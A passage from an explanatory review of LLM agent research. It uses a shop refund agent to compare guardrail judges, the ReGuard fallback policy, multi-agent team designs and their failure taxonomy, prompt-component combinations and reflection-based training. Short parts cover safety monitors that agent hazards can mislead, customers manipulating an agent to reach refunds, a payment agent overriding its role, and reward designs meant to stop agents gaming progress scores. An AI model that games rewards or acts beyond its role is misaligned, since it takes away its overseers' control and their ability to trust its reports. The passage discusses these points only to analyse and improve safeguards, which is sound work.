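These actions are hard to judge because they look like progress. Clearing the whole browsing history does clear the YouTube history, so a judge that compares the action with the instruction finds a match. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead the agent also mislead the guardrail. Judging without a record of the agent's earlier steps may make this worse, since something the agent saw two screens earlier may no longer be visible when the guardrail decides.

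The benchmark detected the damage with simple code that checked, for example, whether files, permissions and settings had changed. This worked because the researchers knew what each task put at risk. If the shop knows that a refund must never touch the toaster and the mugs, a rule can protect them more reliably than a model's judgement of the screen. The judge is more useful for interpreting evidence such as the photograph, and its developers should test it on photographs that customers have actually sent, including misleading ones.

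### Stopping or recovering

An agent can delay a refund while it asks for a clearer photograph, but an agent driving a car towards an obstacle needs a different action to take. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model, ReGuard, to detect dangerous actions and replace them with safer ones. The replacement behaviour is called a fallback policy.

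ReGuard learns from outcomes in a simulator. The developer first defines a safety margin, which is positive when the situation is safe and negative when it is not. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from then on:

*V* = max over policies (min over time of the margin)

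A negative value means that failure can no longer be avoided. ReGuard tries to step in before an action makes failure unavoidable, even if nothing would go wrong at the next step.

Suppose a shopping agent has an $80 basket, a $50 budget, and time to remove two items before checkout. Only the margin at checkout counts, which is the budget minus the total. The two most expensive items cost $20 and $12. Removing both would bring the total to $48, so the value, the best margin the agent can still reach, is $2. If the agent first removes a $5 item, the lowest total it can still reach is $55, and the value falls to −$5. A monitor that checks only the next step would raise no alarm, because removing the $5 item lowers the total.

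Pandya and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare ReGuard with a classifier modelled on Llama Guard and trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. The classifier's only response was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. The car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driving agent tested.

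Adding a fallback policy to the classifier did not substantially improve its results, even though one of the policies had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The fallback policy often took over too late to steer away because the classifier raised the alarm only when a crash was imminent. ReGuard trained its monitor and fallback policy together, so the monitor could learn to intervene while the fallback policy still had time to act.

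When ReGuard drove the whole way, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. It overestimated its ability to recover, and recognised only 56% of the actions from which it could not. In a shopping test with eight baskets, it stayed within budget in seven, but so did GPT-4o without special training, so this test provides no evidence that ReGuard's training helped. In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, whose success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. However, the researchers told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the test mainly measured how well it judged when and how to give advice.

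This kind of training requires a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs, and each guardrail is trained for one fixed definition of failure. Few shops have a realistic simulator of their customers, but a developer can write a simple fallback by hand, such as asking for another photograph and then handing the case to staff. The judge should check each photograph when it arrives. If it checks them only at the refund call, it can still stop the payment, but the agent may already have promised the customer a refund.

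## Dividing the work among specialised agents

A shop that uses one model to talk to customers and another to judge their photographs has already begun to divide the work. It could go further and use separate agents to read the policy, check orders and make payments. This team would differ from a single agent in several ways at once, and a single agent could have some of the same advantages. If the team handles more refunds correctly, its developers will probably credit specialisation, though it may not be the only cause.

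### What a team adds

A multi-agent system can add four things to a single agent: a role name, a distinct procedure or toolset, a separate context, and parallel work.

| Addition | In the refund case | Can one agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Role name | "You are a refunds specialist" | Yes, with one line in its prompt |
| Procedure or toolset | A checklist for late refunds, or sole access to the refund tool | It can have the checklist, but separating access takes a second agent |
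| Separate context | The agent that inspects the photograph never sees the customer's messages | Only if the scaffold clears the context between steps |
| Parallel work | Two agents read the two spring orders at the same time | Partly, if the scaffold can run several tool calls at once |

Giving each agent a separate context can help or harm. An agent that sees only the photograph cannot be swayed by the customer's story, but it also doesn't know that the customer complained about the lid and not the handle. A developer has to decide what each agent passes on, and any handover may leave out something important.

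### Role names and procedures

A role name is the easiest of the four to add, but there is little evidence that it helps. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to write machine-learning programs for five public datasets and scored the programs' predictions. In some prompts, they called the model a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. In others, they gave it an expert's procedure for this kind of work, or a tool that summarised the dataset without suggesting what to do with it.

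The table gives results for the four datasets in which the program had to sort items into classes. The F1 score, here out of 100, is high only if a program finds most members of each class and wrongly includes few other items.

| Dataset | No role | Role name only | Procedure, no role | Summary tool, no role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8–35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
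| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.0–65.8 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

The role names changed almost nothing, while the procedure brought large gains on three of the four datasets without any role name. The summary tool helped on WiFi, where the model apparently needed more information about the data, but not on Yelp or Volkert, where it needed a better method. Similarly, a shop's agent needs a tool if it cannot see order dates and a checklist if it sees them but forgets to ask for photographs, and calling it a "senior refunds officer" would not fix either problem.

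The experiment was limited to one older model, one run per prompt, and single prompts rather than teams. Role names did seem to matter when the model also had the summary tool, with WiFi scores ranging from 62.0 to 78.6, but that could be variation between runs. With both a role name and the procedure, the programs predicted Yelp star ratings perfectly, which is suspicious and could mean that another column in the data revealed the answer.

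However, a test on actual groups of agents supports the same conclusion about role names. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of debating models that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Giving the models explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often the groups failed.

### Several roles in one agent

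A task that benefits from several kinds of expertise may not need several agents. In *One Model, Many Minds*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed roles inside a single model using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change what it writes. They started with vectors for seven roles, including mathematician, doctor and sceptic, and trained a small component to choose and blend vectors for each question, without changing the underlying model.

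The table shows average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| One role, named in the prompt | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| Mixed roles in one agent | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| Best of four multi-agent systems | 69.3% | 72.4% |

The single agent with mixed roles roughly matched the best multi-agent system and used about a twentieth of the tokens. It had an advantage because Zeng and colleagues trained its vectors to answer questions well, while the multi-agent systems relied on prompts. The benchmarks don't involve long sequences of actions, so the result may not carry over to a customer-service agent. A shop that rents a commercial model could not use the method, since it requires access to the model's activations.

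A simpler alternative is to give one agent the same tools and retrieved documents as the whole team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents equipped this way often matched or beat multi-agent workflows, at much lower cost.

### Central coordination and independent work

In a centrally coordinated team, one agent divides the task, gives each worker a part, checks what comes back and combines the results. If a business customer wants to return 30 items from different orders, a coordinator could give ten to each of three workers and check their findings before the shop pays anything. In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and a final step merges their outputs. If two workers disagree about whether an item qualifies, the merged result can still contain both answers.

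There is much less work to divide in a single kettle refund. The agent must find the order to learn its age, and it needs the age to decide whether to ask for a photograph. A second agent would spend most of its time waiting for the first.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this difference matters. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team: independent, centrally coordinated, debating as equals, and a hybrid with a coordinator and workers who could also message one another. Every version had the same tools and task prompts. To match the budgets, the researchers allowed a single agent more rounds of work than each member of a team. One model was withdrawn before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

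The table gives average success rates for three of the five designs. Some figures for independent teams are calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
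| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The strongest evidence for teams comes from financial analysis, where central coordination raised success by 28 percentage points, a relative gain of 80.8%. To assess a merger, for example, one worker studied regulation and news, a second read the company's official filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None needed the others' results. A single agent worked through the same sources one after another and covered them less thoroughly.

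PlanCraft shows the opposite. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three steps. A coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Using separate agents for the first two jobs was pointless, because looking up a recipe takes a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, with relative losses of 39% to 70%.

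Scores on the other four benchmarks changed much less under central coordination. Teams that debated as equals did slightly better than single agents on office tasks (66%) and web research (35%). The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average relative change was −0.3%.

### How far to trust the comparison

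The teams may have used more tokens than the single agents, even though Kim and colleagues report matching total reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per trial. They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centrally coordinated teams, although the two had nearly the same overall success rate. Both figures can be right only if the teams used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because the matched budget left out messages between agents. If so, some of the gain in financial analysis may come from extra computation, and the losses on PlanCraft are worse than they appear because the teams did worse despite using more tokens.

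The experiment also lacks a strong independent baseline. Its independent teams joined their workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the reasoning tests described earlier, majority voting made better use of repeated answers than debate did, so it would be fairer to compare the coordinator with several separate attempts followed by a vote.

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of wrong answers, since single agents already failed 53.4% of tasks and no team could fail 17 times as many. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and coordinated teams 53.7%, which is about 1.2 and 1.0 times the single-agent rate. On average, then, the coordinator prevented the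 harm done by an unchecked merge but did not make the team better than one agent.

The study also proposes a rule of thumb that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests, but its statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The term for diminishing returns from more agents did not pass the strictest checks. The effect that did pass is that systems of every kind score higher on tasks that a single agent does well. Single agents also scored below the threshold on web research and command-line tasks, yet central coordination did not help with either. Whether a task splits into separate parts seems to be a better guide than how often a single agent succeeds.

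### A pipeline of specialists

*PublicAgent*, by Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), divides a job by stage instead of running the parts in parallel. It uses public data to answer questions such as how many adults in the United States have high blood pressure. One agent decides what the question means, for example by defining an adult as someone aged 18 or over. A second finds a suitable dataset, a third writes and runs the analysis, and a fourth writes the report. A coordinator checks the output of each stage and can request another attempt.

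Montazeri and colleagues tested the system on 50 questions with five models. They report that the specialists won 97.5% of comparisons even with the strongest model, and conclude that specialisation helps however capable the model is. They measured quality by averaging four marks out of ten, for factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence. A fuller or better-organised report can earn higher marks on three of the four even if its main number is wrong, so a win is weaker evidence than a correct answer.

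The ablations show which stages matter, but not that each stage needs its own agent. Removing the discovery or analysis agent caused hundreds of severe failures, while removing either of the others mainly lowered the quality of the reports. But removing the discovery agent also removes the step that finds the data, and there is no comparison with a single agent that follows the same four steps with the same tools and checks. The benefit also varied between models, with win rates for the analysis agent ranging from 42% to 96%.

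### How teams fail

A team of agents can fail even if each agent does its own job reasonably well. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into a taxonomy, MAST, with 14 types in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Some of the types | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
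| System design | 44% | Disobeying the task or role, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | The payment agent decides for itself that the kettle qualifies |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent | The policy agent knows that a photograph is required but does not pass this on |
| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | The checker confirms that a refund exists but not that it is for the kettle |

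Much of this also applies to a single agent, which can repeat steps or stop too early. A team is most likely to add failures in the second group.

The labels are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Human annotators reached an agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but on only 15 trajectories. Cemri and colleagues labelled trajectories in bulk with a language model, whose agreement with the human labels was 0.77. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that different language models gave different detailed causes for the same failures. It also found that failed runs often finished without any error message, so developers cannot rely on crashes to show them what went wrong.

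A failure can be common without being damaging. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of its failed runs but only 14% of successful ones, and the other two models showed a similar gap. Some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem, while a faulty final check leaves earlier mistakes uncaught.

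Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks, ChatDev and AG2. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. Clearer role instructions raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new structure, in which work could return to an earlier stage until a reviewing agent approved it, raised the score to 40.6%. Similar repairs to AG2, a framework for conversations between agents, had mixed results.

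The researchers judged these repairs insufficient because many failures remained and ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. The evidence that the repairs worked is also weak. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 tasks. If that was the number, ChatDev solved three more tasks with the new instructions than it did originally, and five more with the new structure. The new structure also allowed more rounds of work, so some of the improvement may come from extra attempts.

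### Agreeing on the wrong answer

To study what happens when agents talk to one another, Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 debates about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, using open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. They then examined 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A language model labelled the failures, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200.

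In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents failed to recover from a mistake. This figure is of limited use, because a group that corrects its mistake usually gets the right answer and so isn't counted as a failure. Comparing the failed debates with 500 successful ones is more useful. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of the debates in each group, and 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. But agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and they held on to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

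The decisive change often came in the second round, because that was when the agents first saw one another's answers. Suppose three agents examine the photograph of the kettle, and two see a crack while the third correctly sees a shadow. If the third agent defers to the others, the group becomes unanimous and wrong, and another round of discussion will probably not help.

When Pitre and colleagues increased the group from three to seven agents, reasoning errors became less common, but groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer, and the overall failure rate did not fall significantly. Putting one agent in charge made groups switch between answers less often but did not reduce failures either. Groups whose agents all used the same model had fewer communication problems but recovered from mistakes less often, perhaps because the agents overlooked the same errors.

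Better evidence made the largest difference. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. A single agent can also retrieve documents, so this gain doesn't justify building a team. For the shop, a second photograph from another angle would probably do more to settle the question than having four more agents examine the first photograph.

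### When to split the work

A team of agents is best suited to a task whose parts are independent and whose results are short and easy to check. Financial research fits because each agent can read a large amount of material and return a few findings. Teams are poorly suited to tasks in which each step depends on the last, or that a single agent can finish in a few steps.

Dividing the work can also make sense for reasons these experiments did not measure. If only one agent can issue refunds, a customer who manipulates the agent that answers messages does not gain direct access to the money. A separate reviewer can judge the evidence without reading the first agent's justifications, and the experiments on stored lessons gave some support to using other models as reviewers. These benefits come from giving agents different access or different evidence, so agents that share the same tools and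 read the same summary would not provide them.

The developer has to weigh this against the information lost in handovers. Suppose each handover loses an essential fact 3% of the time. A refund that passes through three agents has two handovers, and both succeed 94% of the time. If a single agent gets 80% of refunds right, the three specialists would have to get 85% right when both handovers succeed to match it.

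Coordination also takes time and tokens. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent needed 7.2 rounds of reasoning on average, a centrally coordinated team 27.7, and a hybrid team 44.3. The overhead also depends on the software that connects the agents. Orogat and colleagues built the same small trip-planning task in two frameworks. The task took four model calls and 138 input tokens with a fixed workflow in LangGraph, and seven calls and 2,677 tokens in CrewAI, where agents delegate to one another by role.

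Token use rises steeply when every agent has to agree. In another of Orogat and colleagues' tests, agents had to settle on a single shared value by exchanging messages. They agreed consistently only when each agent could message all the others. Four agents used about 24,000 tokens to agree, while 100 agents used 2.6 million, more than 100 times as many. Agents needed far fewer connections for tasks in which each only had to avoid conflicts with its neighbours. A developer can therefore save many tokens by letting one agent or program make the final decision instead of requiring consensus.

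A good handover contains the original request and the evidence as well as the conclusion. Otherwise the next agent may work on a garbled version of the task, as some of the expert teams mentioned earlier did. The shop could use code to copy the customer's message, the order number and the photograph into fixed fields, and let the agent add only its finding. A weak model may not manage to fill in a strict form itself. When CrewAI required plans in a fixed format, Qwen 7B broke the format on 84.7% of school mathematics problems, while the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 never did.

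Using cheaper models for some of a team's agents can cancel out the team's benefits. In Kim and colleagues' web-research tests, centrally coordinated teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used the strong model throughout. Teams with strong workers and a weaker coordinator did better than the reverse for all three model families, so if the budget allows only some strong models, the workers should usually get them.

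For ordinary refunds, the shop should start with one agent that has the full policy, a checklist and the right tools, and add a second only for a job that needs different access or fresh evidence. But if a recall of faulty kettles affects 300 customers, workers can check each order without knowing about the others, and a coordinator can review the exceptions. A single component should still issue and record all the refunds, because otherwise two workers that receive the same order could both refund it.

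## What the remedies add to more capable models, alone and combined

A developer could give the shop's agent a plan, a memory for lessons, a reflection step and a guardrail all at once. Each of these remedies may have helped in its own experiment, but they may not help when combined, or when the shop switches to a better model.

### Five components in every combination

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of a few hundred characters in the prompt. The reflection block was an instruction to consider, after each observation, whether the agent had learned something useful and was any closer to the answer. Unlike in Reflexion, the agent got no outside feedback or second trial.

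The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The HotpotQA score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Components | HotpotQA (average of ten runs) | GSM8K (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | 22% |
| Tools, reflection | 0.193 | 33% |
| Tools, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.220 | 43% |
| Tools, memory, structured reasoning, reflection | not reported | 42% |
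| All five | 0.177 | 24% |

Adding reflection to tools made the agent better at mathematics but worse at looking up facts. The drop in fact lookup, measured on HotpotQA, is unlikely to be chance. The agent with all five components scored poorly on GSM8K, mainly because of planning, since it scored 42% with the other four alone.

No single component explains the losses on HotpotQA. Liu examined 19 questions that the agent answered well with tools alone but failed with all five components. Planning disrupted 84% of them, memory and reflection 68% each, and structured reasoning 58%. On 13 of the 19, the agent could use at least one extra component without doing worse.

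In the published GSM8K scores, a developer who started with tools, then added reflection, then structured reasoning, would have seen an improvement at each step and reached the best combination. These scores contradict Liu's claim that every single addition to tools lowers the score, which Liu also uses to warn against adding components one at a time.

### Reflection's average contribution

Liu summarises the 32 results by calculating a Shapley value for each component. This game theory measure averages what a component adds over every order in which a developer could switch on all five. Reflection is equally likely to come in any of the five positions, so its Shapley value is the average of the five rows below. The figures are calculated from the 8B model's HotpotQA scores in a single run.

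| Components already present | Number of combinations | Average change when reflection joins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +0.003 |
| One | 4 | −0.024 |
| Two | 6 | +0.014 |
| Three | 4 | +0.028 |
| Four | 1 | 0.000 |

Reflection's value is +0.004 on HotpotQA and +0.065 on GSM8K. The five components' values add up to the difference between the full agent and the bare model, so reflection accounts for 6.5 of the 24 percentage points that the full agent gained on GSM8K, and for almost nothing on HotpotQA.

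A Shapley value near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. In this run, reflection lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 when added to tools alone, and raised it by 0.107 when added to tools, planning and structured reasoning. Over ten runs, however, it lowered the score of the latter combination by 0.011. The ten-run results include five pairs of agents that differ only in reflection. Reflection lowered the score in four pairs and raised it by 0.005 in the fifth, so it probably harmed agents with tools slightly on this task. The Shapley value also gives equal weight to combinations without tools, in which the agent lacked the command for submitting an answer.

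Liu calls the losses "cross-component interference", but the study is stronger evidence that some components do not suit a task than that they interfere with one another. A statistical model that gave each component a fixed effect predicted the HotpotQA scores better than one that also allowed for interactions between pairs.

The experiment was also small, with 100 questions per benchmark and mostly one run per combination. The agent could take at most four steps, which gave planning and memory little chance to help. All five components were instructions in a prompt, so the results provide little evidence about guardrails in code or reflection between trials.

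### The same components in larger models

Reflection looked more useful with Llama 3.1 70B. On HotpotQA, adding it to tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. It also helped in six of the seven other combinations that included tools. The exception was the full set, where adding reflection to the other four components lowered the score from 0.429 to 0.372.

These results come from single runs, so chance could explain much of the pattern. Liu reports that in every setting tested, some smaller combination matched or beat the full set. That would usually happen even if all the combinations were equally good, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The 8B model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs. With that much variation, the best of 16 equally good combinations would score about 0.07 above the average, which is the same as the gap between the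 best combination and the full set at 70B.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components made almost no difference. Liu suggests that capable models tolerate unnecessary instructions better. But Haiku scored below the best 70B combination, so something in the set-up, such as the four-step limit, may have kept all its scores at about the same level. If the shop's agent runs on a model like this, extra prompt components may use more tokens without improving its results.

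### Remembered lessons with a hard check

Two remedies are more likely to complement each other if they act at different points. In *Meta-Policy Reflexion*, a language model turns each failure into a general rule, and the agent sees the relevant rules in its prompt on later tasks. A guardrail then blocks any action that breaks a constraint, and the agent has to choose again or take a safe fallback action. In the refund case, a rule would remind the agent to ask for a photograph, and the guardrail would stop the payment if the agent tried to pay without one.

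Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Meta-Policy Reflexion* with Qwen3 32B on ALFWorld's household tasks. They collected rules over five rounds on 60 training tasks, froze the memory, and ran the agent once on each of 74 other tasks. For comparison, they ran Reflexion for six rounds directly on those 74 tasks.

| Version | Rounds on the test tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 6 | 86.9% |
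| Remembered rules | 1 | 87.8% |
| Remembered rules and hard check | 1 | 91.4% |

With the remembered rules, the agent matched Reflexion without retrying any test tasks, which is useful for an agent that cannot repeat actions such as refunds. The hard check added 3.6 points, or just under three tasks, and removed about 30% of the remaining failures.

The experiment does not show what the check or the memory achieves alone, because Wu and colleagues report no test of the check without the memory and no single-attempt baseline with neither. A fair test of any two remedies would include neither, each one alone, and both. The paper also describes the constraints inconsistently, sometimes as rules from the memory and sometimes as rules set by the environment or the user. If they were only ALFWorld's list of valid commands, the check prevented malformed actions and had little to do with lessons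 from failure.

ALFWorld suits this method unusually well. The agent solved every training task by the third round, and the researchers acknowledge that the tasks share strong regularities. In less regular work, turning lessons into hard constraints is risky. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often misdiagnose their failures, and a hard check would enforce the wrong lessons too. Wu and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes work, people approve any rule before it becomes a hard constraint.

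### Learned rules in stronger models

MAPLE is a phone agent that also learns rules from experience. Before each action, it predicts how the screen will change. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with the result and records a general fact about the interface, such as what a certain icon opens, in a playbook. It retrieves the facts that fit the current task and screen. It also keeps notes on the task in progress.

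*MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared its agent with one that also reflects after each step but has no playbook, notes or predictions. The comparison used the benchmarks MobileWorld, which has 161 long tasks that often involve several apps, and AndroidWorld, which has 116 shorter ones.

| Model | MobileWorld: baseline | MobileWorld: MAPLE | AndroidWorld: baseline | AndroidWorld: MAPLE |
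|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 14.3% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 25.5% | 28.0% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 31.7% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4% | 60.2% | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.7% | 59.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 77.6% | 81.9% |

On MobileWorld, MAPLE helped the four weaker models but not the two strongest. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 102 tasks with or without it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 96 with it and 101 without. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models recover well by exploring, and that the playbook's rules stop them too soon. Both models took about one fewer step per task with MAPLE, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

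A difference of five tasks could easily be chance, and both models improved on AndroidWorld, so the results are weak evidence that learned rules harm strong models. They do suggest that a scaffold's benefit on a weaker model is a poor guide to its benefit on a stronger one. If the shop upgrades its model, it should rerun the comparison with and without each component.

A model can also be too limited to use the rules. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash-Lite a minimal thinking budget, MAPLE lowered its success rate on MobileWorld from 29.2% to 22.4%. With a high budget, MAPLE helped. The playbook apparently gave the model more to consider than it could handle with so little reasoning.

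Simpler changes brought gains of similar size. With Gemini 3 Flash, the baseline solved 14 of the 44 MobileWorld tasks in which the user leaves out something the agent needs. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction on when to ask the user, it solved 23, and MAPLE with the same instruction solved 30. More than half of the total improvement came from the instruction. On AndroidWorld, tripling the number of steps MAPLE could take raised its success rate from 75.9% to 81.0%, a slightly larger gain than MAPLE had brought over the baseline.

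### Reminders on long tasks

A different kind of memory has helped Claude models on longer tasks. An agent may read a requirement and break it 40 steps later, even though it is still in the agent's context. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, added a second agent that watches for this. At regular intervals, it reads the most recent steps and updates a store of facts, requirements and failed attempts. It then either sends the working agent a short reminder or stays silent. It might remind the shop's agent, for instance, that the customer asked about the kettle and not the toaster.

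With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0's command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-bench. Part of these gains may come from using a stronger model to monitor a weaker one. When Opus 4.6 also performed the tasks, the gains were 2.4 and 2.5 points, within the normal variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents.

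Selective reminders also worked better in the experiments than reminding the agent every time, showing it the whole memory store, or giving it general advice. This fits the results from MAPLE and Liu's combinations, in which extra text sometimes distracted the agent. The memory agent still adds model calls, so a fair comparison needs equal budgets.

### From a prompt to a training signal

Developers can also train a model to reflect, so that it needs less scaffolding. One reason is that models often reflect badly when prompted to. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had models estimate before each WebShop action how much of the task they had completed. This lowered GPT-5.1's success rate from 42.8% to 36.3% and DeepSeek's from 57.4% to 53.5%. In one case, the model mistook an available colour for one it had already selected,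 and judged the task 80% complete.

Success rates rose to 47.3% for GPT-5.1 and 59.6% for DeepSeek when the prompt included example runs with progress estimates written after the outcome was known. The same examples with made-up estimates gave 45.3% and 57.8%, so some of the improvement came from seeing the runs themselves.

Ma and colleagues then used hindsight to train small Qwen models. A model first learns the format from successful runs that a separate model, DeepSeek-V4, has annotated. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earns a reward more likely. The model estimates its progress while it acts, and again for every step once it knows the outcome. It earns rewards for completing the task, for making the two sets of estimates agree, and for each action that moved the task forward in hindsight:

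progress reward = *β* × (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)

*p*ₜ is the fraction of the task estimated in hindsight to be complete just before action *t*, and *β* sets the weight given to progress. Suppose the kettle refund was 30% complete before the agent asked for a photograph and 60% complete once the photograph arrived. The request then earns 0.3 × *β*. These rewards mainly show which actions deserve credit. Over a whole run, they add up to *β* times the difference between the last and first estimates, so the agent cannot increase the total by adding steps that merely look productive.

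On WebShop, this raised average success by 5.8 to 11.6 points across three model sizes, compared with reinforcement learning that prompted for progress estimates but didn't reward them. The first training stage accounts for some of the gain. Models that went through the same first stage but then trained without progress rewards finished 4.7 to 6.6 points behind the full method. On ALFWorld, the largest model did no better with the full method than with a simpler version that only penalised badly formatted estimates. The method relies on the model's own estimates because these tasks have no objective measure of partial progress.

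### Training only on explanations

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a coding agent on nothing but its own explanations. Their method, ROFT, repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a software task.
2. It reads a shortened record of the attempt and any test results, then writes four short explanations. Each one names an important decision, the evidence for or against it, a correction if needed, and when the lesson applies.
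3. Training makes the words of these explanations more likely, given the record. It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token of the explanation.
4. The updated model attempts new tasks without seeing the explanations.

ROFT applies no reward to the actions and uses explanations of both failed and successful attempts. In one failed attempt, the model renamed a parameter in one function because it clashed with a database field, but missed the same clash in another function. In its explanation, the model recommended checking related functions for the same problem. Reflexion would put that advice in the next prompt, whereas ROFT changes the model itself.

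The table shows what share of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems Qwen3.5 4B solves when trained with ROFT and with other methods. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several attempts at each task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

| Method | What the model learns to produce | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 44.2% |
| ERL | Successful retries and the reflections that led to them | 45.6% |
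| CFT | Critiques by a separate model, GPT-6 Luna | 46.0% |
| SCFT | Critiques and revisions that led to correct solutions | 46.8% |
| SSD | All its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0% |
| GRPO | Its better attempts | 48.0% |
| ROFT | Explanations of its own attempts | 49.2% |

ROFT solved 25 more problems than the untrained model but only six more than GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance. It has a clearer advantage in training speed, solving 49.0% after 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. With the 9B version, ROFT solved 58.8% and GRPO 55.8%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the untrained model solved 23.9% and GRPO 25.3%. The paper gives ROFT's score as 26.8% in one place and 29.0% in another.

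Training on unfiltered attempts already raised the score to 47.0%, so the explanations may account for only about two of the five points gained. The model scored 49.2% whether or not it knew the final test result when it wrote the explanations. Even without the final result, it could see the output of tests it had run itself, so it still had some feedback.

Light and colleagues also report that ROFT can learn from tasks the model has never solved. GRPO cannot, because when every attempt fails, none is better than the others. They trained on single tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, and success rose to 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another. However, a model that succeeds 4% of the time would fail 64 attempts in a row about one time in 14, so this is weak evidence that training taught the model something new.

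### Practising recovery from errors

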